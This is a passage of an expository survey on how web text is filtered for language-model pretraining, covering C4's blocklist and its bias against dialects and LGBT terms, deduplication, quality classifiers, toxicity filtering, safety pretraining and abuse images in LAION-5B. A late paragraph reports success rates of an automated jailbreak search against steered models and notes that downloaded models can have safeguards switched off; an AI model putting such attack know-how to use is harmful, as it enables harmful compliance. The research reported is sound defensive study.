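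Some of C4's English text was machine-translated. Google's patent site translates foreign patents into English by machine, and more than a tenth of C4's roughly 90,000 patents came from offices that require another language. That figure is an upper bound on the machine-translated share, because some of those offices also accept translations from applicants. For some older patents, one program extracted text from the scanned page and another translated it, so the result contains errors from both. All of this text passed the 0.99 language threshold. The English text may not have been written or checked by a person, even though patents have a known origin and a responsible publisher.

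Dodge and colleagues also searched C4 for the questions and answers of standard tests. A model that has seen the answers in training can repeat them without being able to do the task. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, they found exact copies of 1.9% to 24.9% of the reference answers in tests that ask a model to write text. The highest figure was for a test based on short summaries of Reddit posts. For XSum, which asks for one-sentence summaries of news stories, it was 15.5%. C4 also contained 53.6% of the sentences that a model has to judge in a test built from Wikipedia, but only 1.8% of that test's questions. For tests that ask a model to choose a category, they found no case in which the correct labels had entered the crawl along with the questions.

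Finally, they looked for a link between sentiment in the text and bias in a model. They gave UnifiedQA, a model built on T5, 294,000 questions that required it to choose between people of two ethnicities, such as whether an Arab woman or a Jewish woman was a bad driver. The model associated "Jewish" with the favourable answer 67% of the time and "Arab" 37% of the time. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally charged words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% for "Arab". That gap narrowed to 4.5 points in the corpus's *New York Times* articles and vanished in those from Al Jazeera. These results show only a correlation, because Dodge and colleagues did not retrain a model on altered text to test whether the corpus caused the bias.

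### Whose text the blocklist removed

The blocklist was made to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggested completions, but C4's filter removed every page that contained a listed word. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without this rule and got 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens, so the blocklist alone had removed about 8% of pages and 21% of tokens. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that stayed. A long page has more chances to contain a listed word, so the rule is more likely to remove long documents, whatever their subject.

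They took a random sample of 100,000 of the removed pages and had a program sort it into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, containing 31% of the pages, were mainly sexual. Some of the rest contained hate speech, which the rule was also meant to catch, but others covered medicine, law, politics, religion and infant care.

They then checked 22 sets of terms for identities. For each one, they compared how often a mention and a removal occurred together with how often they would by chance, using the formula

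log [ *p*(mention and removal) / ( *p*(mention) × *p*(removal) ) ]

A score of zero means no connection between a term and removal, and a higher score means the rule removes pages with that term more often than chance would predict. Terms for sexual orientation, including "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual" and "heterosexual", scored higher than any terms for race or ethnicity. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 removed documents and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

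Dialect made a large difference too. Dodge and colleagues classified each page by English dialect, using a statistical model built from 60 million tweets and US census data.

| Variety of English | Share of pages the blocklist removed | Share of C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The model learned from tweets and may misjudge longer web pages, but that alone is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference in removal rates. Even so, the blocklist explains only part of the imbalance. If it removed 42% of the African American English pages, restoring them would raise that dialect's share of the corpus from 0.07% to about 0.11%. The crawl and the earlier rules must account for most of the shortage, unless the model fails to recognise the dialect on web pages.

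Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word blocklists to filter web text. They point out that a listed word can be harmless, depending on who uses it and where, and that hateful writing often contains no listed word.

### Removing copies

C4's seventh rule finds only passages that match exactly. Later developers also look for near copies. Comparing billions of pages in pairs would take far too long, so many of them use a method called MinHash. It splits each page into overlapping runs of five words and computes short fingerprints from them, in such a way that the chance of two pages agreeing on any one fingerprint equals *s*, the share of their word runs that they have in common. Penedo and colleagues computed 112 fingerprints per page in 14 groups of eight, and treated two pages as copies if they agreed on a whole group. The probability of that is

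1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

which is about 5% for pages with half their word runs in common, 77% for pages with three quarters in common, and more than 99.9% for pages with nine tenths in common.

Removing copies saves training time and makes a model less likely to recite its training text. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a report on Portuguese language models, cites an earlier finding that deduplication makes models emit memorised text ten times less often. Penedo and colleagues therefore expected more deduplication to be better. They first removed near copies across all 96 of their snapshots, working from newest to oldest and deleting anything they had already seen. This left four trillion tokens, but a model trained on them was hardly better than one trained without deduplication.

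To find out why, they examined a snapshot from 2013 that had lost 90% of its text. They trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that had survived, and another on 171 billion tokens from the discarded part, after removing the copies within it. The model trained on the discarded text did better. The surviving pages had more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords, probably because useful pages stay online and get copied, so they turn up again in later crawls, while much of what appears only once is junk that soon vanishes.

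Penedo and colleagues then deduplicated each snapshot separately. This kept 20 trillion tokens and produced a much better model, although a page that stayed online for years could now appear dozens of times. For Dolma 3, the dataset behind Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues instead removed copies across all their crawls, accepting that this would discard a sign of quality, and then repeated the pages their classifier scored highest. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extended the FineWeb method to other languages, found that the benefit of deduplication varied greatly between languages and did not appear to depend on how much text a language had. Even the languages that gained little did better when the developers used the number of copies of a page to decide how often to repeat it.

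Developers who combine published datasets have to deduplicate again, because the datasets draw on the same archive. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a project on small models for phones and similar devices, merged Dolma 3 with two other filtered crawls and further sources, then removed 11.6% of the tokens as duplicates.

### Teaching a filter by example

Rules about punctuation and length can remove a menu, but they cannot distinguish a good explanation from a sales pitch, so developers train a classifier filter on examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes the one OpenAI trained for GPT-3. Its positive examples were Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit, and its negative examples were raw Common Crawl pages. The classifier gives each word a weight according to which set it is more typical of, adds up the weights for a page and converts the total into a score between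 0 and 1.

The researchers did not use a fixed cut-off. They drew a random number for each page and kept the page if the number was greater than one minus its score. With the distribution they used, the probability of keeping a page is

(2 − score)^(−α)

where a larger α makes the filter stricter. *The Pile* (2021), which describes the mixed corpus of that name, used the same rule with α = 3. A page with a perfect score always stayed, a page scoring 0.5 had a 30% chance, and a page scoring zero had a 12.5% chance. Overall the filter kept 24% of the pages, and raising α to 9 would have cut that to 6%.

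Newer filters use different examples of good text.

| Corpus | Examples of good text | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's crawl data | Wikipedia, books, pages linked from Reddit | About 1% by size, after deduplication as well |
| FineWeb-Edu | Pages that a language model rated as educational | 9% of tokens |
| DCLM-Baseline | Instructions with answers, popular explanations from Reddit | 10% of documents |
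| Dolma 3 | The same, plus chatbot conversations | 33% of documents, with the best repeated |

For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3 to rate the educational value of 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. Their prompt focused on school pupils so that the ratings would not just favour technical papers. Running Llama 3 on all of FineWeb would have cost too much, so they trained a small classifier to imitate its ratings and kept pages scoring at least 3. This reduced the dataset from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. Models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU and 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions, compared with 33% and 46% for models trained on FineWeb.

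The gain came with a narrower range of subjects. FineWeb-Edu has more about education and history than FineWeb, and less about business, entertainment and travel. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was also worse at predicting text from Reddit and from most broad web collections. Penedo and colleagues chose 3 as the threshold partly to limit the drop in scores on HellaSwag and similar tests.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) ran the most systematic comparison in *DataComp-LM* (DCLM). They extracted 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and fixed the training recipe, so that any difference between two models of the same size would come from the data. Their main measure, Core, averages 22 tests on a scale where random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. With 1.4-billion-parameter models, text that had gone through only rules and deduplication scored 27.5. Prompting a language model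 to judge whether each page was helpful raised the score to 28.6. Keeping pages that a small language model could predict easily instead raised it to 29.0. The best method, a simple classifier similar to GPT-3's that uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words, scored 30.2.

Text extraction, an earlier step, made at least as much difference. At the same model size, extracting text from the original web pages instead of using Common Crawl's plain-text version raised the Core score from 20.7 to over 24. C4 used the plain-text version, so some of its rules removed menus that better extraction would have left out.

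Li and colleagues kept the top 10% of documents, which worked better than keeping 15% or 20%. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on 280 billion tokens of the filtered text scored 50.8% on MMLU, compared with 45.8% for a Llama 2 model of the same size trained on seven times as much text. Leaked test questions don't seem to explain the higher score, because scores rose slightly after Li and colleagues removed passages that matched MMLU and HellaSwag questions.

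According to *SmolLM2* (2025), a report on another small model, training on FineWeb-Edu gives better results on tests of school knowledge, while DCLM-Baseline gives better results on everyday reasoning. A 60:40 mixture of the two keeps most of both advantages. Repeating the best pages, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Dolma 3, can also work better than keeping one copy of everything above a quality cut-off. When they needed 250 billion tokens from a pool of a trillion, several copies of the top 5%, topped up with single copies of other text, gave better results than one copy of the top quarter. *MobileLLM-R2* scores each text by its estimated effect on target skills, such as coding, without training a new quality classifier.

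### How far trust carries over

All these filters use a small sample to decide what to keep from an enormous crawl. Li and colleagues trained their classifier using about 200,000 examples of good text and applied it to a pool that had started with 200 billion documents. Wikipedia makes up a tiny part of a modern corpus, so text of this kind now has its influence mostly as an example of what to keep. GPT-3's filter relied on the assumption that if Wikipedia and published books are trustworthy, pages that resemble them should be better than average.

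Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) tested that assumption in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* They rebuilt GPT-3's filter from its published description, using similar sources. It distinguished its reference texts from ordinary crawl pages 92% of the time. They then ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools and analysed 10,000 of the opinion pieces. Articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than articles about food, and sports articles scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length added nine points, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by five. The filter also gave higher scores to articles from schools in wealthier, more urban areas.

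These preferences fit the examples the filter was trained on. In the open copy of the Reddit-linked pages, 1% of websites supplied three quarters of the documents, and most of the biggest were British and American news outlets. The filter had learned to recognize the subjects and tone of professional news, but not accuracy. Gururangan and colleagues found that its scores did not match either factuality ratings of news sources or literary awards.

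Li and colleagues tested the assumption differently. They varied only the filter's positive examples, then trained seven-billion-parameter models on the pages each version kept.

| Positive examples | Core score |
|---|---|
| Instructions with answers, and Reddit explanations | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages, as for GPT-3 | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia alone | 35.7 |
| Reddit-linked pages alone | 34.7 |

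RefinedWeb, an earlier corpus that used rules and deduplication but no quality classifier, scored 36.9 at the same scale, so a filter trained on Wikipedia alone did worse than no classifier. The best examples came from anonymous Reddit users and from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection written largely by language models. Neither source is trusted in the strict sense, but their text makes good examples because it resembles what people want from a chatbot, and perhaps also what is in the tests.

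Training directly on trusted text has also become somewhat less useful. Li and colleagues replaced a third of each of several web corpora with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and Stack Exchange answers, then trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on the mixtures.

| Web text | Core alone | Core with a third from chosen sources |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 23.7 | 25.9 |
| RefinedWeb | 25.1 | 26.5 |
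| DCLM-Baseline | 31.1 | 29.9 |

The chosen sources improved the weaker corpora but lowered the best one's score by 1.2 points. That loss is small, and Li and colleagues had little chance to measure how much scores vary between identical runs. Core also mainly tests language understanding. They added separate collections of code and mathematics for their largest model because DCLM-Baseline is weak in both.

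A classifier of this kind uses only the words on a page, so it learns nothing from the examples about a page's origin. One method Li and colleagues tried used evidence from outside the page. It kept the fifth of pages with the highest PageRank, a measure of how many other pages link to a page and how prominent those pages are. PageRank is closer to a reputation than anything a writer can put into the text, but filtering by it lowered Core from 27.5 to 26.1. A developer who filters for test scores would therefore drop that method and keep the word-based classifier.

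## Removing toxic and illegal material

Toxic text usually means text that is profane, sexually explicit, insulting or threatening. Quality filters do little to remove it, so developers who want to remove it need a separate filter. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) scored C4 and the Pile for both quality and toxicity, and found that the most toxic documents had higher quality scores than the least toxic ones. Books probably explain part of this, since they are carefully edited but contain more profanity and sex than the other sources in the Pile.

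### How filters find toxic text

The method that needs the least computing power is a blocklist of web addresses. Hugging Face used one for FineWeb, and Meta used one for Llama 3. Arnett, Jones and colleagues point out in *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) that blocklists may work well against pornography, which has its own sites, but do not deal with the abuse that appears all over the ordinary web.

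Word lists, such as C4's blocklist, ignore context. Arnett and colleagues found many uses of "bitch" in a collection of historical newspapers, and every one referred to a female dog or other animal. The compilers of ROOTS, the corpus behind the BLOOM language model, used a milder rule that dropped only pages with a high proportion of words typical of pornographic spam.

Classifiers learn from labelled examples rather than following fixed rules. The best-known is Jigsaw's Perspective API, which was trained on comments from online forums that annotators had marked as obscene, insulting, threatening or hostile to a group. It predicts how annotators would judge a text and gives it a score from 0 to 1. Its documentation suggests a cut-off anywhere between 0.3 and 0.9, so developers must decide how strictly to filter. Longpre and colleagues consider it far more accurate than simple rules, but it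 labels some neutral text as toxic and reflects its annotators' values. Jigsaw can also change it at any time, so other teams may be unable to reproduce a filter built on it.

A toxicity classifier trained on modern web text can misjudge other kinds of text. When Arnett and colleagues tried one on Common Corpus, which includes many texts from the 18th and 19th centuries, it gave higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters or with words like "fear" and "army". They built a replacement that rates discrimination by race, gender, religion and disability, as well as violence, each from 0 to 3. They checked their labelling instructions against a handful of human-annotated passages, had Llama 3.1 label two million samples, and trained a small classifier on about 640,000 of them. But Llama 3.1 was very sensitive to any description of violence, so the new classifier may well penalise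 a newspaper's account of a battle.

### What removal does to a model

Longpre and colleagues ran the first large controlled test of whether these filters improve a model's behaviour. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 built without its blocklist, each excluding documents above a different Perspective score. They then gave each model prompts meant to draw out toxic text and used Perspective to score the output. They also tested how well the models recognised offensive text, by training them further on labelled examples and having them classify new ones. The table shows how the results differ from those of a model trained on all the text.

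| Filter | Share of text kept | Toxic text generated | Toxic text recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop scores above 0.95 | 98% | no change | −0.7% |
| Drop scores above 0.9 | 95% | −9% | −0.9% |
| Drop scores above 0.7 | 86% | −24% | −1.6% |
| Drop scores above 0.5 | 76% | −35% | −1.8% |
| Drop scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52% | −5.2% |
| C4's word list | 79% | −26% | −1.8% |
| Drop the *least* toxic documents | 92% | +16% | +1.4% |

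The strictest filter halved the toxic output but removed two fifths of the training text. It also made the models worse at recognizing toxic text. Most of that loss came from two sets of deliberately difficult examples, on which scores fell from 89.0 to 82.1 and from 84.2 to 75.6. Models like these are useful for moderating online discussions, where the difficult cases matter most.

The classifier also removed less text than the word list for about the same reduction in toxic output. With a cut-off of 0.7, it removed 14% of the text, while the list removed 21%. On the Pile, with a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier removed 19% and the list removed 29%.

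Filtering also lowered scores on question-answering tests unrelated to toxicity, by 2.7% at the strictest setting. Longpre and colleagues suggest this may be because the models had less text to learn from. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because removing the least toxic 8% of documents also shrank the corpus but raised the scores by 1.7%.

The table may somewhat overstate the gains, since Perspective was used both to select the text for removal and to score the results. *IF-GUIDE* (2025), which proposes a different way to detoxify models, deliberately uses one classifier for both filtering and evaluation and describes this as the best case for a filter.

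Choosing reputable sources doesn't solve the problem either. Longpre and colleagues removed one type of source at a time from the Pile and trained a new model on the rest. Toxic output fell by 6.2% when they removed the books and rose by 4.2% when they removed Wikipedia. Removing the books also lowered question-answering performance by 2.7%. A developer who replaced web pages with published books would know more about where the text came from, but might not get a less toxic model.

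Longpre and colleagues concluded that pretraining should give priority to recognising toxic text, because other methods can reduce toxic output later.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and added toxic text. (They are a different team from the one behind DataComp-LM.) They started from a theory about how models store concepts. Inside a model, each piece of text becomes a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. A concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in that space. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some of the directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept *j*:

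max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over all *j* ≠ *i*

Here *v*ᵢ is an arrow of length one in the direction of concept *i*. The value is 0 if the arrow is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. Entanglement makes a concept hard to suppress, because pushing the model away from toxicity also disturbs other concepts that share its direction.

The researchers first trained a tiny model to represent 12 patterns as arrows in four dimensions. With so few dimensions, at least one pair of arrows must overlap by √(8/44), or about 0.43. A pattern that was rare in the training data was more entangled, meaning that its arrow overlapped more with others, but its entanglement fell towards the average of the other patterns as the researchers added more examples of it. If toxicity works the same way, a model that has read little toxic text will not represent toxicity as clearly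 distinct from other concepts.

To test this on language, they trained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4, about 20 billion tokens. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content, in steps of 5% up to 25%, and trained two models on each mixture. They then used probes, simple classifiers that predict whether the input is toxic from the activity of one small component of the model. Probes on the model with the most 4chan text were about one percentage point more accurate on average. This difference is small, but more components reached high accuracy, and those are the ones that matter for the next step.

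That step is steering, in which a program shifts the activity of 30 chosen components away from the toxic direction while the model writes. The table compares models trained with and without 4chan posts, before and after steering. It also includes preference training, a common post-training method that makes better answers more likely than worse ones. ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts are collections of prompts. Scores run from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more toxic output. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text.

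| Training text | Later treatment | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| With 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| C4 only | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| With 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| C4 only | Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| With 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
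| C4 only | Preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| With 10% 4chan | Preference training | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Training on 4chan posts made the model more toxic than the clean model before steering, but less toxic after both were steered. Strong steering almost eliminated toxic output on ToxiGen but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, so the fairest comparison is between settings that harm prediction by similar amounts. Weak steering of the 4chan model harmed prediction slightly less than medium steering of the clean model. It also led to much less toxic output on ToxiGen and about the same amount on RealToxicityPrompts. When 4chan posts made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity after steering began to rise again.

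One small model is enough to show that removing toxic text does not always lead to a less toxic product. The preference-training results also make it less likely that the effect is specific to steering, although supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on sample answers, showed only a slight benefit (37.6 against 39.3 on ToxiGen).

The 10% figure may not suit other training runs, and Li and colleagues tell developers to find their own. In a run the size of Olmo 3's, 10% would be about 590 billion tokens of forum abuse. A model trained on trillions of tokens of web text is also exposed to a great deal of toxic writing even when a filter removes most of it, so it may already represent toxicity clearly. C4 and 4chan are extremes, and the experiment did not compare an ordinary crawl with a filtered version of the same crawl.

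Li and colleagues also tested steering against an automated search for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack worked on 80% of 200 requests for the clean model and 82% for the 4chan model. With strong steering, it worked on 46% and 38.5% respectively. The difference between the two steered models is only 15 requests, which is too few to be confident that the 4chan text helped. Steering also protects a model only while it is on, and anyone who can download the 4chan model can turn it off, leaving a model more toxic than the clean one.

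### Labelling, rewriting and later training

Developers can also keep a bad page in the training data and label it as bad. In one method that Li and colleagues used for comparison, each training text begins with a sentence stating whether it is toxic, and at run time the developer begins the prompt with the "non-toxic" sentence. A model trained this way scored 19.0 on ToxiGen, less than half the clean model's score, but its score of 30.1 on RealToxicityPrompts was hardly any improvement.

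Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tested deletion, rewriting and labelling together. They rated web pages for harm from 0 to 5, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the corpus, and then gave every model the same kind of safety training. Few of the models then complied with harmful requests, and the choice of pretraining data seemed to matter little. But when the researchers trained the models a little further on harmless school mathematics problems, much of the safety training wore off. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model complied with after this extra training. Each row from the third onwards adds something to the row above it.

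| Pretraining text | Harmful requests complied with |
|---|---|
| All pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages rated 0 for harm | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of pages rated 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals based on pages rated 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons based on the same pages | 20.0% |
| Plus harm tags, with a search that avoids them | about 8% |

Deleting every page with any sign of harm made the model slightly worse than one trained without filtering. Maini and colleagues think the model hadn't learned how to respond to unsafe text because it had never seen any.

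Llama 3.1 rewrote harmful pages to explain the harm, in formats such as classroom lectures. For the refusals, a model converted the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant declines a request and gives a reason. These additions contain examples of the behaviour that the test rewards, so their benefit is unsurprising. The ten-point drop between the second and third rows is the clearest evidence for rewriting harmful pages rather than deleting them.

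The developers inserted special tokens, called harm tags, at 5% of the positions in harmful passages. As the trained model writes, a search procedure compares several continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to a tag. When the developers used tags only in post-training, the model still complied with about 30% of harmful requests after further training on mathematics, so the tags seem to work much better if the model learns them early.

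Rewriting can lose information. One of the original pages in *Safety Pretraining* describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. Llama 3.1 rewrote it as a conversation between a parent and child, and the printed excerpt mentions neither the year nor the city. Rewriting is also a large job. Maini and colleagues produced about 100 billion tokens of rewritten text.

In a follow-up paper, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models on safe pages alone for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of training, then added the rewritten pages, refusals and tags for the remainder. The models that never got these additions were again the least safe before post-training. With ordinary text generation, the safest models were those that got them after 20% or 60% of training, but the tag-avoiding search worked best when the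 tags had been there from the start. Scores on general tests differed by less than two points. The two papers share some authors, the data and the model size, so the second is only weak independent confirmation of the first.

Other work on rewriting is smaller in scale. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) rewrote a toxic corpus and trained GPT2-XL, a 2019 model, on the result. Toxic words became much rarer in the model's output, though its replies to toxic prompts also became somewhat shorter. For old texts, Arnett and colleagues propose adding content warnings to mildly toxic passages and rewriting the most toxic ones.

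These results concern how a model tends to behave, and filtering may work better against specific knowledge, such as how to make a weapon. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) hypothesizes that a model needs precise facts for tasks like making a weapon but can be rude or compliant without them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) adds that even a model trained on filtered text has seen most toxic words in harmless contexts, so it has no easy way to tell a toxic passage from an unfamiliar one.

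The remaining option is to leave toxic text to post-training. Its safety depends on who controls the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can check its output and retrain it when something goes wrong. Arnett and colleagues point out that once developers release a model for download, they can't put anything between it and the user. The mathematics experiment also suggests that users could weaken the model's safety training without trying to. In practice, developers combine methods. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual content and personal data out of the pretraining corpus, then training a separate model on safety and merging its behaviour into the final one. For text that is offensive but legal, the experiments so far support a light filter with labels or rewriting over strict deletion, although none of the models tested had more than 1.7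 billion parameters.

### Illegal material

These trade-offs don't apply to images of child sexual abuse. Possessing them is a crime in most of the world, and each new copy harms the child again (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026, *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*). So a developer cannot keep even a small share of them to help the model recognise such images.

The best-known failure involved LAION-5B, a dataset of more than five billion captioned images. LAION, a German non-profit, released it in March 2022, and systems including the image generator Stable Diffusion used it. LAION's volunteers had searched Common Crawl's pages for images and used the descriptions in the page code as captions. They used a program to discard images that did not match their captions, but this did not check whether the images were legal. The dataset contained the images' web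 addresses instead of the image files, so users had to download the images themselves.

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected links to child abuse images in the LAION-5B dataset, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008. The researchers used classifiers, searches for similar images and automatic comparison with known abuse images, without viewing the images themselves, and passed what they found to child-protection organisations. LAION withdrew LAION-5B and an earlier dataset, and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. The withdrawal did not affect copies that other people had already downloaded, or models already trained on them.

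The suspected links made up fewer than one in 1.5 million entries. A sample small enough for a person to read would probably contain none, so a developer has to check every file automatically.

The standard check is perceptual hashing. A program reduces each image to a short fingerprint that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses the image, then compares it with a list of fingerprints of confirmed abuse images. An ordinary file fingerprint would change completely if a single pixel changed. Matching is fast and nobody has to look at the images, but it catches only those that investigators have already found and listed, so it misses new photographs and newly generated images. The IWF, a British organisation that works to remove such material online, found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

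Finding previously unknown abuse images requires a classifier, and Rodriguez and colleagues say that platforms have had only a few to choose from, with little published evidence of how well they work. In November 2026 OpenAI released a free classifier to approved organisations, along with an evaluation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that it would flag 48% fewer user uploads than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive images. At one company that tried it, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images. Approved organisations must have a way to review flagged images and report them to the American clearing house for such cases, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026).

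These figures come from user uploads, and abuse images may be much rarer in a web crawl. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless image in 10,000. In a dataset the size of LAION-5B, it would flag about 500,000 harmless images, far more than the 3,226 suspected links. A dataset developer can accept this, because dropping all of those images removes only 0.01% of the dataset. A platform has to be more careful, since a false flag could lead it to close an innocent person's account. Dataset developers can therefore use a much stricter setting than platforms, together with matching.

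Outsiders could check LAION-5B because LAION had published it, but most companies keep their training data private. Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that xAI trained its chatbot Grok on abuse images. Outsiders cannot test that allegation without access to the data.

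## Checking whose writing the filters remove

Filters for toxic or low-quality text remove some groups' writing more often than others'. Dodge and colleagues found that C4's blocklist removed pages in African American English far more often than other pages. A group's writing can also be scarce because little of it was on the web. Developers need to tell these causes apart, since loosening a filter cannot restore pages that the crawler never collected.

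The two causes multiply. If a pass rate is the percentage of text that a filter keeps, then

share after filtering = share before filtering × (group's pass rate ÷ overall pass rate)

*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) studied a filter built on CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption matches an image. In a random sample of 100,000 image-caption pairs from the web, 35.5% had English captions. The filter kept 48% of the English pairs but only about 30% of all pairs, which raised the English share to about 57%. The filter probably favored English because CLIP was trained on English captions.

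Researchers need both the filter and the unfiltered text to measure a pass rate, and they often have to rebuild the filter from a published description. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveys 55 technical reports on language models and training data and finds that few developers now release their filtering code. The reports for ten of the models it lists, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, mention no filter for harmful text.

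### What the web over-represents

Stranisci and Hardmeier also measured who gets written about. They took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot, searched them for people's names, and looked the names up in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. Women accounted for 21% of the mentions and Westerners for 84%. The method counts only people who have a Wikipedia article, and Wikipedia covers more men than women and more Westerners than non-Westerners, so the true imbalance is probably smaller.

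A page can mention people who didn't write it. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for text written in the variety they call African American Language. They ran 12 open corpora through the dialect classifier that Dodge and colleagues had used. The table shows most of the results.

| Corpus | Documents classified as African American Language |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (lightly filtered) | 0.18% |
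| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| C4 without its blocklist | 0.11% |
| The Pile | 0.08% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| OpenWebText (pages linked from Reddit) | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

Even the least filtered corpus contains very little African American English. Black Americans make up more than a tenth of the US population, although many do not use this variety and those who do may not write in it online.

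The true figures may be lower still. Three native speakers checked 1,054 of the C4 documents the classifier had picked out. They found features of the variety in 45% of the documents where the classifier was 50% to 60% confident, but in only 23% of those where it was at least 90% confident. Many of the documents without these features were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The classifier could also have missed pages that mix the variety with mainstream English.

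Some of the text with these features is a poor guide to how people speak. The annotators thought that 51% of such texts in C4 were probably not written by native speakers. Most of those looked machine-made, and others came from companies imitating the style on social media. At least 12% of the C4 documents that the classifier picked out shared a run of eight tokens with hip hop lyrics. A model trained on this material would learn the variety partly from advertisements and songs.

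Hateful text makes up a small share of web data, but that share can change from one version of a dataset to the next. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) compared captions from LAION-400M, which has 400 million images, with captions from the English part of LAION-5B, which has more than two billion. They counted a caption if a classifier gave it a probability above 0.5 of being hateful, aggressive or aimed at a particular group. The rate rose from 0.298% in samples from the smaller dataset to 0.344% in samples from the larger one, a relative increase of about 15%, which is too large for sampling error to explain. The higher rate implies about eight million such captions in the larger dataset.

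Birhane and colleagues interpret this as harm from scale, but comparing two datasets is not enough to show that size was the cause. LAION had also lowered the minimum CLIP score for an image from 0.30 to 0.28, which they suggest as a possible explanation. LAION may also have drawn on worse parts of Common Crawl as it expanded. The classifier may also count some political argument as hate, since it gave a hatefulness score of 0.90 to a caption complaining that Joe Biden's spending would benefit illegal immigrants.

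Evidence on political balance is more indirect, because it doesn't measure the politics of the text in a corpus. GPT-3's quality filter learned partly from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which 43% of Reddit users called themselves liberal and 19% conservative. The filter also gave higher average scores to school newspapers from Democratic-leaning counties, but those counties tend to be more urban.

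Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, tried to download about a million images from the cleaned version of LAION-5B and found 79,902 usable faces in the 46% that were still online. They estimated age, gender and race with two different programs. Both programs found a concentration of people aged 20 to 39 and classified between 50% and 60% of faces as White. One estimated the male share at 57% to 61% and the other at above 70%, which shows how rough such estimates are. LAION had already applied its CLIP filter, so these figures combine any imbalance the filter caused with imbalance already present in the scraped images.

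Hong and colleagues separated the two for a similar dataset. In about 11,000 images with a single face, a program labelled 42% more faces male than female before filtering and 64% more afterwards. They call this exclusion amplification, where the filter removes a larger share of what was already scarce. The pattern was not universal, since faces classified as White were the most common but passed the filter less often than those classified as Black or Latino.

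### What seven text filters took away

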